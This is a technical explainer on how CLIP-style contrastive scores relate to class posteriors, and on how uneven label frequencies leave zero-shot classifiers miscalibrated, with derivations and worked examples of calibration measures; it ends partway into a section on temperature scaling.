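# Correcting zero-shot classifiers built on contrastive similarity scores when some labels are much commoner than others

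## How zero-shot classification works and what calibrated probabilities are

Zero-shot classification means sorting images into categories with a model that has not been trained on labelled examples of those categories. The user supplies the category names in ordinary words, and the model compares each image with each name and picks the closest. The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Many similar models now exist, including ALIGN, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP, but Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* that CLIP was still the most widely used in research.

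The calculation that picks the closest name also gives a percentage for every name on the list. Whether anyone can take those percentages at face value depends on how common each category is where people use the model, and the calculation does not take this into account.

### From an image to a percentage

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Each training step took a large batch of pairs and moved each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The networks learned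 which text goes with which picture without being given class labels such as "dog", and classification uses that ability after training.

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, measures how close they are and runs from −1 to 1. To classify an image, the user first writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for each of the K candidate classes, usually from a template. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu et al., 2023) describes a common refinement that uses 80 templates ("a bad photo of a …", "a sculpture of a …") for each class and averages the 80 resulting embeddings. Either way, each class has one text embedding, and the same K embeddings are used for every image.

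Two steps then lead to a percentage. The program multiplies each cosine by a constant, the logit scale, which gives the contrastive score:

$$s(x, t_k) = \text{logit scale} \times \cos(\text{image } x, \text{prompt } t_k)$$

It then passes the K scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp s(x, t_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp s(x, t_j)}$$

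Radford and colleagues trained the logit scale along with CLIP's other parameters and capped it at 100, the value that CLIP users normally work with. Some papers instead give its inverse, the temperature. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with a temperature of 0.01.

Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a wolf", the only two candidate labels. Multiplying by a scale of 100 gives scores of 28 and 25. The softmax depends only on their difference, and a difference of 3 makes "dog" e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as "wolf", so the output is about 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for wolf. With a scale of 1, the same cosines would give 0.507 and 0.493, so nearly all of the apparent confidence comes from the scale.

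Gaps this small are normal. In the documentation for OpenAI's *CLIP*, a sample program classifies one picture from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images in 100 classes, and prints 65.31% for "snake", 12.29% for "turtle" and 3.83% for "sweet pepper". The first two figures imply that the cosines for snake and turtle differ by about 0.017.

The softmax output for a label also depends on which other labels are listed. If the user adds "a photo of a husky" to the dog-and-wolf example, and that prompt also has a cosine of 0.28, the output for "dog" drops from 0.95 to 0.49, even though the photograph and the dog prompt are the same. The output is therefore a probability only on the assumption that exactly one of the listed labels is right. The formula also has no term for how common dogs and wolves are. In theory, the trained score approximates a density ratio, which leaves out the label's own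 frequency.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Three terms from probability theory help define what the percentage should mean. The class prior, written π, is the frequency of a class in a given population. The likelihood, p(x | k), is the probability of an input like x among members of class k. The posterior, p(k | x), is the probability of class k given the input, which is the share of inputs like x in that population that belong to k. A user who sees "95% dog" will take it for a posterior.

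Bayes' rule connects the three. Its most convenient form here compares two classes, a and b, by their odds:

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x \mid b)} \times \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}$$

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. If a detector flags 80% of the endoscopy images that show an early cancer and 10% of those that do not, a flag is eight times as probable with cancer as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 8. In a collection where half the images show cancer, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds after a flag are 8 to 1, and the probability of cancer is 89%. A flag from the same detector provides the same evidence in routine screening, but with one cancerous image for every hundred normal ones, the posterior odds are 8 to 100 and the probability is 7%.

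### The best decision depends on the loss

Turning a posterior into a decision requires a loss function. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule with the lowest expected loss in a given population among all rules that use the same inputs. If every mistake has the same loss, the optimal rule is to choose the class with the highest posterior, which also maximises accuracy. If losses differ, let $c_{jk}$ be the loss from deciding $k$ when the truth is $j$. The optimal decision is then the $k$ that minimises $\sum_j c_{jk}\, p(j \mid x)$.

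The best label for the flagged image, which has a 7% chance of showing cancer, depends on the goal. To maximise accuracy, the classifier should choose "no cancer", which is correct 93 times in 100. If missing a cancer is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, it should choose "cancer", because the expected harm of ignoring the flag equals about 3.7 false alarms, while that of acting on it equals about 0.9. Researchers who work with uneven classes often report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, which counts rare and common classes equally. This weighting cancels the prior, so the rule that maximises balanced accuracy compares only the likelihoods. Here it would also choose "cancer", because the likelihoods favour it by 8 to 1.

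Taking the label with the highest score is therefore one decision rule among several, though software applies it by default. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* that this rule is optimal only if the scores are calibrated, and only for certain metrics. These include accuracy but not the F1 score or the Matthews correlation coefficient, which are both popular in medical imaging. Godau and colleagues also reviewed 53 published works that used the same medical datasets as their own study. About three quarters did not report a decision rule, and Godau and colleagues strongly suspect that the researchers simply took the highest score.

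### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label, $\hat{p}$ for the confidence attached to it and y for the true label,

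$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability on the left is taken over a joint distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration depends on the population as well as the model. If a program labelled every flagged endoscopy image "89% cancer", that figure would be correct for the half-and-half collection but too high by a factor of twelve in screening.

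Calibration in this sense is also a fairly weak requirement. A program that ignored the image and answered "no cancer, 99% sure" every time would be right for 100 of 101 screening images, so it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would never find a tumour. Guo and colleagues mention a stricter measure, the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. Its average over a population is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true posterior.

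A classifier can use one set of scores to rank the candidate labels, pick the right one and give it a trustworthy probability, and it can do one of these well while failing at another. A model that gives a picture of a wolf 0.28 for "dog", 0.27 for "wolf" and far less for 98 other animals has ranked the labels almost perfectly but still has the top one wrong. With two labels whose similarity scores differ by 0.03, reducing the logit scale from 100 to 50 lowers the top label's probability from 0.95 to 0.82 without changing which label wins. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proves that dividing all scores by any positive temperature preserves the complete ranking of the classes, and that a higher temperature always lowers the confidence in the top label unless all the scores are equal.

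Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a modern 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The modern network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the older network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. Liang and colleagues report something similar for CLIP with test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompts separately for each test image. Across eleven image collections, tuning raised average accuracy from 63.95% to 65.19%, but it also raised the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 4.33% to 11.30%.

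### Pretraining data, target population, benchmark

Plain zero-shot CLIP's figure of 4.33% is low, and Liang and colleagues say that it and earlier work confirm that CLIP is generally well calibrated. But the figure applies to the mix of labels in those eleven datasets. Any statement about class frequencies must specify which of three distributions it refers to.

One is the pretraining data. Radford and colleagues assembled their 400 million pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 query terms, and they kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. This evens out the search terms to some extent, but users still don't know how often images of wolves were paired with the word "wolf". Outsiders cannot count these pairs themselves. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that the pretraining data of zero-shot models is generally inaccessible, often because it is proprietary.

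The target population is the stream of inputs, with their labels, that the classifier will be applied to in use, and π denotes its label frequencies. In *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2026) treat the label frequencies in pretraining and in use as separate unknowns and argue that a mismatch between them can bias CLIP's predictions.

The third is the test benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images that researchers assembled to compare methods. Its class frequencies are mostly chosen by whoever built it, often so that each class has the same number of images. For each of their test sets, Shin and colleagues list the ratio of the most common class's frequency to the rarest's. The table gives this ratio for eight test sets, whose names all also appear among the eleven collections of Liang and colleagues.

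| Test set | Content | Classes | Commonest class ÷ rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | objects and animals | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | 1.00 |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 1.00 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 1.14 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 10 | 1.67 |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 196 | 2.83 |
| Flowers102 | flowers | 102 | 11.90 |
| Caltech101 | objects | 101 | 49.06 |

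Most of the datasets on the list are close to balanced, but Flowers102 and Caltech101 are not. On an exactly balanced test set, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, so a classifier loses no accuracy by ignoring class frequencies. Radford and colleagues remarked that it is unclear what real task a benchmark like CIFAR-10 (ten equally common classes) measures.

In deployment, one label can be far more common than the others. *NACTI* is a collection of 3.7 million images from automatic wildlife cameras in North America, covering 48 species and subspecies. *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (2025) reports that 2.1 million of them show domestic cows. It capped every class at 100,000 images before training, which is a sensible way to save time and avoid overfitting but also removes most of the cow images. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which presents a CLIP-style model for recognising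 species, did something similar with its test data. It drew on five camera-trap collections to make its benchmark more realistic, then sampled the images so that the species were balanced.

Medicine has the most uneven ratios. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, ran a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition doctors monitor with regular endoscopies. The public training set had 2,937 normal images and 158 cancerous ones, or about 19 to 1. The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 cancerous ones, or about 7 to 1. The organisers assumed a ratio of 100 to 1 in routine monitoring, so they computed the results on 1,000 resampled versions of the test set with that ratio. Eleven teams completed the final round. Several of their detectors separated cancerous from normal images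 well overall, but when the threshold was set to catch 90% of the cancers, the share of alarms that were correct was low for most of them.

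## What a contrastive score measures and how it differs from a posterior

CLIP is trained to match each image with its own caption. Apart from a constant, the best possible score for this task is the logarithm of a density ratio, which compares how often a caption accompanies similar images with how often it appears overall. A caption therefore doesn't score higher just because it is common. The score is a suitable measure of how well a text fits an image, but it isn't the probability of a label given the image, and the two can rank labels in opposite orders.

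### Learning a ratio by comparison

The method is older than CLIP. Noise-contrastive estimation (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) fits statistical models whose probabilities are hard to scale to sum to one. It mixes real samples with random noise and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the mixture is half real and half noise, and real samples are three times as dense as noise at some point, the best classifier gives odds of 3 to 1 that a sample at that point is real. Its output therefore gives the ratio of the two densities. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, trace the idea from noise-contrastive estimation through word2vec, which learned word embeddings from neighbouring words, to CLIP and SigLIP.

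Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced the loss that CLIP uses, and named it InfoNCE, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It replaces the yes-or-no decision with a task in which the model must find the one true sample among N − 1 random ones. They chose to learn a ratio instead of a full distribution because an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label from a list of 1,024 categories contains only 10. A model that had to reproduce the whole distribution of images for each label would use most of its capacity on details unrelated to the label.

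### Deriving the best score

The task is to find the caption that matches an image x in a list of N captions. The matching caption is in a random position and is drawn from p(t | x), the distribution of captions that accompany images like x. The other N − 1 are drawn from p(t), the distribution of captions in the whole dataset.

If the match is in position i, the probability of this particular list is $p(t_i \mid x)\prod_{l \neq i} p(t_l)$. All positions are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

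$$P(\text{match is } i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_N) = \frac{p(t_i \mid x)\prod_{l \neq i} p(t_l)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(t_j \mid x)\prod_{l \neq j} p(t_l)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the product of all N caption frequencies simplifies this to

$$P(\text{match is } i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_N) = \frac{p(t_i \mid x)/p(t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(t_j \mid x)/p(t_j)}$$

Training minimises the log loss, so the model does best when its stated probabilities equal these. CLIP's stated probability for position i is $\exp s(x,t_i)$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all N captions. The two expressions agree on every possible list only if $\exp s(x,t)$ equals the ratio times some factor that is the same for all captions. Taking logarithms,

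$$s(x, t) = \log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} + g(x)$$

where g(x) can be any function of the image. As van den Oord and colleagues point out, the number of wrong candidates has dropped out of the answer.

By the definition of conditional probability, the same ratio has three forms:

$$\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} = \frac{p(x \mid t)}{p(x)} = \frac{p(x, t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

The logarithm of this ratio has long been called pointwise mutual information. A ratio of 1 means that the image makes the caption neither more nor less likely, and a ratio of 50 means that the caption is fifty times as common with images like this one as in general. Uchiyama and colleagues used CLIP to estimate the average log ratio between each caption in MSCOCO and the images that go with it. Near the bottom of their ranking were several copies of "There is no image here to provide a caption for", which fits all images about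 equally well.

The formula leaves open whether some quite different score might do equally well. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, rule this out. Their Lemma 3.2 states that a score minimises the contrastive loss if and only if it has the form

$$s(x, t) = \tau \log \frac{p^+_x(t)}{p^-_x(t)} + g(x)$$

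Here $p^+_x$ is the distribution of matching texts for x, and $p^-_x$ is the distribution of texts in the comparison group. For CLIP, these are p(t | x) and p(t). The temperature τ appears because their s is the similarity before it is multiplied by the logit scale. Their loss compares each match with the whole population of captions instead of a finite batch. It also leaves the match out of the comparison group, which they consider negligible when there are many wrong candidates.

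In the proof, any score defines a caption distribution for each image, $q_x(t)$, proportional to $p^-_x(t)\exp(s(x,t)/\tau)$. Li and colleagues show that the loss exceeds its minimum by exactly τ times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true $p^+_x$ and $q_x$. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal, so the loss is minimized when $q_x = p^+_x$. Solving this equation for the score gives the formula in the lemma.

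### Why g(x) is harmless and h(t) is not

The term g(x) survives because adding the same number to every score of one image leaves all of that image's softmax outputs unchanged. CLIP also trains in the opposite direction, where a text has to pick its own image from a batch. The derivation is the same with the roles exchanged, and the best score is

$$s(x, t) = \log \frac{p(x \mid t)}{p(x)} + h(t)$$

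The ratio is the same as before, but the free term now depends on the text. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) expresses this term as a factor multiplying the density ratio. Training in one direction leaves the factor undetermined, and it can be any function of the variable that is held fixed while candidates for the other are compared.

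Zero-shot classification compares one image with K texts. Write r(x, t) for the density ratio. If the score contains g(x), the softmax output for class k is

$$\frac{e^{g(x)}\, r(x,t_k)}{\sum_j e^{g(x)}\, r(x,t_j)} = \frac{r(x,t_k)}{\sum_j r(x,t_j)}$$

and g(x) has no effect. If the score contains h(t), each class has its own factor $e^{h(t_k)}$, and nothing cancels. Suppose h is 0 for "a photo of a dog" and 2 for "a photo of a wolf". For any animal that fits the two descriptions equally well, the softmax gives wolf a probability of 0.88. Yet such scores could be perfect at the text-to-image task, because that task never compares two texts.

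The image-to-text half of the training is therefore the half that makes scores comparable between classes. Training on both halves also reduces g(x) to a constant. The log ratio minimises the loss for each half, so any score that minimises the sum must minimise both losses and fit both formulas. If no pairing has probability zero, this means g(x) = h(t) for every image and every text, so both must equal the same constant.

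Other derivations reach the same result. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, prove that the log ratio is a global minimiser of the two-direction loss at any batch size. They study pairs made of two altered copies of one picture, but the loss has the same form as CLIP's. Saporta, Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting with Symile*, extend the approach to three or more kinds of data and give the best score as the log ratio plus a constant. Their lemma covers a loss in which only one kind of data does the picking, so the constant could differ between individual pickers. In their full training loss, each kind of data picks in turn, so the constant must be the same for all of them.

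Because of the remaining constant, a score can be interpreted only by its difference from another score for the same image. The score of 28 for "dog" in the earlier example does not mean that the caption is e²⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, times as likely as usual. If the model has reached the optimum, the 3-point lead over "wolf" means that the density ratio for dog is about 20 times that for wolf. Trained models only approximate the optimum, and they may retain a class offset of the same form as h(t).

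### A softmax over prompts assumes equally common classes

For now, treat the prompt and the class as the same event, so that an image belongs to class k exactly when its caption is $t_k$. Real captions are less tidy, and *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) gives conditions under which sets of texts can stand in for classes. With this simplification, the form p(x | t)/p(x) of the density ratio shows what the softmax computes:

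$$p_k = \frac{p(x \mid t_k)/p(x)}{\sum_j p(x \mid t_j)/p(x)} = \frac{p(x \mid t_k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid t_j)}$$

Bayes' rule for a population with class prior π gives

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(x \mid t_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid t_j)}$$

The two agree for every image only when every π equals 1/K. CLIP's percentages are therefore a posterior for a population in which every listed class is equally common. The caption frequencies in the pretraining data don't affect this because they cancel out.

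The user's list of labels therefore determines the implied population. Someone who lists nine breeds of dog and one label for cats gets the posterior for a collection that is 90% dogs. Merging the nine breeds into one label would lower the implied share of dogs to 50%, even with the same model and pictures.

Saporta and colleagues show that the conditional distribution over candidates is the exponential of each candidate's score times its prior probability, rescaled to sum to one. The usual zero-shot procedure skips the multiplication by the prior and picks the candidate with the highest score.

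### An image whose best label has the lower score

Suppose 30% of the captions in a dataset are "dog" and 0.1% are "corgi", and each image has exactly one caption. A photo shows a small, blurred animal with short legs. Among images that look like this one, 60% have the caption "dog" and 5% have "corgi".

| | "dog" | "corgi" |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency, p(t) | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Frequency for images like this, p(t \| x) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
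| Density ratio | 2 | 50 |
| Log of the ratio | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| Softmax over the two labels | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Posterior, if only these two are possible | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The posterior favours "dog" by 12 to 1, while the score favours "corgi" by 25 to 1. These odds differ by a factor of 300, which is how many times more common "dog" is than "corgi". With a logit scale of 100, the two labels' cosine similarities differ by only 0.032, about the same as in the earlier example of the dog and the wolf.

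Which answer is more often correct depends on how common each caption is among the images being classified. If the captions are as frequent as in the dataset, "dog" is correct for 12 out of every 13 images like this one that have either caption. If a benchmark has as many images labeled "corgi" as "dog", "corgi" is correct for 25 out of every 26 such images.

A common label also has a low maximum score. Since p(t | x) cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/p(t), which is 3.3 for "dog" and 1,000 for "corgi". "Dog" can therefore outscore "corgi" only if the probability of "corgi" given the image is below about 0.3%.

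During training, the batch contains the frequency information missing from the scores. Suppose a batch has 10,000 captions, of which about 3,000 are "dog" and 10 are "corgi". For the blurred photograph, the softmax gives each "dog" position about 0.02% and each "corgi" position about 0.5%. Summed over all positions, these give the correct posteriors of 60% for "dog" and 5% for "corgi". A zero-shot classifier uses the same scores but lists each label only once, so repetition no longer makes up for the low score of "dog".

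### What optimal ranking guarantees

Li and colleagues also study how well the scores work for retrieval, which means finding the items that match a query. They draw one caption from p(t | x) and another from p(t), and measure how often the first scores higher, counting ties as half. This is a form of AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. In Theorem 3.1, they state that every score that minimises the contrastive loss also maximises this measure. This is because a score maximises the measure whenever it orders each image's captions from highest to lowest density ratio, and adding g(x) to all of an image's scores does not change that order.

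No real model reaches the minimum, so Theorem 3.4 covers scores that fall short of it. Write $\mathcal{E}(s)$ for the ranking measure, $\mathcal{L}(s)$ for the contrastive loss, and a star for the best achievable value of each. Then

$$\mathcal{E}^* - \mathcal{E}(s) \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\tau}\left(\mathcal{L}(s) - \mathcal{L}^*\right)}$$

The proof starts by writing the excess loss as τ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence. When that divergence is small, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the two distributions can differ. Li and colleagues then show that if a score puts two captions in the wrong order, the implied distribution must differ from the true one by an amount that grows with the gap between the captions' density ratios.

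The temperature cancels because the loss contains a factor of τ. If the average log loss is ε above its minimum, the ranking measure is at most √(2ε) below its best value. An excess of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 0.2, and quartering the excess halves the bound. Random scores already reach 0.5 on this measure, so with an excess of 0.125 or more the theorem no longer guarantees anything better than chance. Nobody can calculate the excess for a model like CLIP, since that would require the true density ratios. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the ranking measure must approach its best value as the loss approaches its minimum.

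The "best" ranking here orders labels by their density ratios. In the example above, the probability that the measure compares a matching "corgi" with a random "dog" is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, and the probability that it compares a matching "dog" with a random "corgi" is 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006. Ranking "corgi" first is therefore correct 25 times as often as ranking "dog" first, even though "dog" is twelve times as likely to be the caption. A model can rank perfectly by this measure and still choose the less probable label.

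Good ranking does not make the percentages trustworthy either, since a different logit scale would change them but not the order. The measure is also an average over all images and captions in the pretraining data, so it can be high even when the few prompts on a particular user's list are poorly ordered. The same theorem, applied to the text-to-image half, concerns the ranking of images for one text. Adding h(t) does not affect that ranking, so the theorem does not rule out a label whose scores are too high on every image.

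The number of wrong candidates does not change the optimum, but it affects how close training gets to it. Li and colleagues trained CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million anchor pairs, with a pool of wrong candidates between 1% and 100% of that size. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and retrieval on two other collections improved as the pool grew, then levelled off. Their theory predicts this pattern. When there are few wrong candidates, most of the error comes from sampling them, and once there are enough, only more image–text pairs help.

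### The sigmoid loss

SigLIP decides separately for each image-text pair in the batch whether the two belong together, rather than choosing among N captions. It adds a learned constant b, the logit bias, to the score and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For each image, the batch contains one matching text and ν texts that belong to other images. Uchiyama and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to this mixture. A matching text comes from p(t | x) and the others come from p(t), so the probability that a given text is the match is

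$$P(\text{match} \mid x, t) = \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t \mid x) + \nu\, p(t)}$$

The odds of a match are therefore the density ratio divided by ν. Since the sigmoid turns log odds into a probability, the best score satisfies

$$s(x, t) + b = \log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)} - \log \nu$$

The output contains the same density ratio as CLIP's and ν, the number of mismatched texts per match in training. With the batch of 32,768 that CLIP's developers used, ν is 32,767. The blurred photograph would then have a match probability of 0.00006 for "dog" and 0.0015 for "corgi". Even an image that was certain to have the caption "dog" would reach only 0.0001, because nearly 10,000 of the other texts in the batch would also be "dog". These probabilities are correct for a pair taken at random from the training batch, but they do not measure how likely the picture is to show a dog. Doubling the batch size would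 roughly halve these probabilities.

Unlike CLIP's loss, this one leaves no free term, because adding a constant to all of one image's scores would change every match probability for that image. Ryu and colleagues treat both losses as cases of one scheme, in which the candidates may include a "none of these" option. With that option, the optimal score gives the density ratio exactly, and noise-contrastive estimation is the case with a single candidate. InfoNCE lacks the option, so it leaves the free term. Adding the option gave Ryu and colleagues better estimates of mutual information, the average of the log density ratio, but the resulting embeddings did no better on other tasks.

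For zero-shot classification, both losses give the posterior for equally common classes, because b and log ν are the same for every class and cancel in a softmax over K prompts. The difference between the losses matters only if a user reads SigLIP's sigmoid output for each label as a probability.

### Checks against known ratios

Uchiyama and colleagues tested both derivations on artificial data, where they could calculate the true density ratios. They used 8 or 16 labels as captions, and each "image" was a point drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around its label's centre, in 2 to 512 dimensions. They trained small networks with each loss. The ratios from the CLIP loss accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true ones in all ten settings. Those from the SigLIP loss accounted for more than 97% in four settings but only 9% in the worst, which had 16 labels and 64 dimensions.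 So although the SigLIP loss completely determines the ratio in theory, the trained networks did not always learn it, even in a simple problem.

Nobody can run this test on real images, because the true ratios are unknown. Uchiyama and colleagues instead used the scores to estimate the ratio p(x | t)/p(x) for a prompt such as "A photo of pets", then trained a new CLIP model with each image weighted by that ratio, so that pet-like images had more influence. Partway through training, the model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate on the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection than one trained without this weighting. To avoid numerical overflow, however, they had reduced the logit scale from nearly 100 to 10, which amounts to using the tenth root of the estimated ratio. The gain is evidence that images with higher scores are more relevant to the prompt, but only weak evidence that a score difference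 of 3 corresponds to a twentyfold difference in the density ratio.

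## How uneven label frequencies make the predictions wrong, and how to measure it

A softmax over prompts treats all listed classes as equally common, so it gives rare classes probabilities that are too high, even if the model has learned the density ratios perfectly. We can calculate the error in a small example, which also shows that the most widely reported measure of calibration can miss it completely.

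### A rare class that makes up 1% of cases

Suppose 1% of a wildlife camera's pictures show a rare species and the other 99% show a common look-alike. A zero-shot classifier with one prompt per species correctly labels 95% of the pictures of each species. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the gap between the two scores is always the same size, so the classifier has only two possible outputs.

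A picture for which the classifier picks the rare species has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The ideal score gap is log 19 ≈ 2.94, or about 0.029 in cosine similarity at a logit scale of 100, and the softmax turns it into a probability of 0.95 for the rare species. For all other pictures the gap is −2.94 and the probability is 0.05. In 10,000 pictures, the counts are:

| Classifier's pick | Rare species | Common species | Stated probability of "rare" | Actual share of rare |
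|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 95 | 495 | 0.95 | 0.161 |
| Common | 5 | 9,405 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

When the classifier gives a picture a 95% probability of showing the rare species, only 16% of such pictures do. When it gives the rare species a probability of 5%, that figure is about 94 times too high.

With 5,000 pictures of each species, the same classifier would label 4,750 pictures of the rare species and 250 of the common one as "rare", so 95% of those labels would be right. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on balanced data, so better training would not remove the error. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) makes the same point about the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is calibrated in the population it was built for but needs a correction once the class frequencies change.

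Accuracy is a poor measure here. The classifier is right for 9,500 of the 10,000 pictures, or 95%, and finds 95 of the 100 rare ones. A program that always answers "common" is right 99% of the time but finds no rare pictures. Always answering "common" would still be the most accurate rule if the probabilities were correct, because a picture with a 16% chance of showing the rare species is more likely to show the common one. But with correct probabilities, a biologist would know that about one in six flagged pictures shows the rare species, which helps in deciding whether to look through all 590.

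### What each measure detects and misses

A reliability diagram groups predictions by stated probability and plots the observed frequency in each group against the average stated probability. If a point is on the diagonal, the probabilities in that group are calibrated. They are too high if it is below. For the rare species, the diagram has two points, at (0.05, 0.0005) and (0.95, 0.16), both below the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, so researchers often print a histogram with it.

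The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. In its usual form it considers only the top label, the class with the highest probability. The evaluator sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{average confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

In the example, every prediction has a confidence of 0.95 in its top label, and 95% of the predictions are right, so the top-label ECE is zero. The 590 predictions of "rare" are far too confident and the 9,410 predictions of "common" are slightly too cautious, but the two errors cancel because all the predictions fall in the same bin. They cancel exactly only because the classifier is equally reliable for both species, but errors can partly cancel in other cases.

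Class-wise calibration error avoids this by taking each class in turn, binning all inputs by the probability they received for that class, and averaging the resulting errors over the classes. For the rare species it is

$$0.059 \times |0.95 - 0.161| + 0.941 \times |0.05 - 0.0005| \approx 0.093$$

With two classes, the figure for the common species is the same, so the average is also 0.093. The table compares several measures for the classifier, the true posterior, and a program that gives the rare species a 1% chance for every picture.

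| Measure | Classifier, 50% rare | Classifier, 1% rare | True posterior, 1% rare | Always "1%", 1% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Top-label ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class-wise error | 0 | 0.093 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0085 | 0.0099 |
| Average stated probability of "rare" | 0.50 | 0.103 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

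*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) calls top-label calibration the weakest form of calibration. One remedy is to calculate the error separately for each predicted class. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) does this for a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on data with seven uneven classes, and finds much larger errors for the three least likely classes. In the camera example, the error is 0.79 for predictions of "rare" and 0.05 for predictions of "common".

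Even without cancellation, a rare class has little weight in the ECE. If only 0.2% of predictions are for that class, they can add at most 0.002 to the total, even if they are all wrong. Class-wise error has a similar problem when there are many classes. The probabilities for each image add up to one, so the errors for all K classes sum to at most 2, and their average is at most 2/K. With 1,000 classes, even a terrible classifier has an average error of at most 0.002. The errors for individual classes are more informative than their average.

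Both calibration errors also depend on bin width. Errors can cancel within wide bins, while narrow bins may hold so few cases that chance alone produces gaps. The program that ignores the picture scores zero on both measures.

Log loss does distinguish that program from the true posterior, because it depends on how informative the predictions are as well as how well calibrated they are. But its best possible value varies with the population, so a log loss needs to be compared with a baseline from the same population. For example, the classifier's log loss is 0.199 in both populations. On balanced data, that is the best possible value with this signal. When only 1% of cases have the rare label, the true posterior achieves 0.030, and even predicting 1% for every picture gives 0.056.

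The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The table uses the probability of the rare species, but a common version sums over all classes. The score depends on the population in the same way, and it is less sensitive to very small probabilities. The true posterior scores 0.0085 and the program that ignores the picture scores 0.0099, so finding almost all the rare cases hardly changes the score.

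The simplest check compares the average stated probability of each class with its true share. Here the average for the rare species is 10.3%, but only 1% of the pictures show it. The difference equals the class-wise error of 0.093 because all the stated probabilities for the rare species are too high. When some are too high and others too low, the average can match the true share even though individual predictions are wrong. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, used a version of this check to find errors that remained after temperature scaling.

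### Why one temperature cannot repair the error

Temperature scaling is the standard way to recalibrate a classifier. It divides all scores by a constant T, which the user chooses to minimise the log loss on labelled examples. Values of T above 1 lower the model's confidence.

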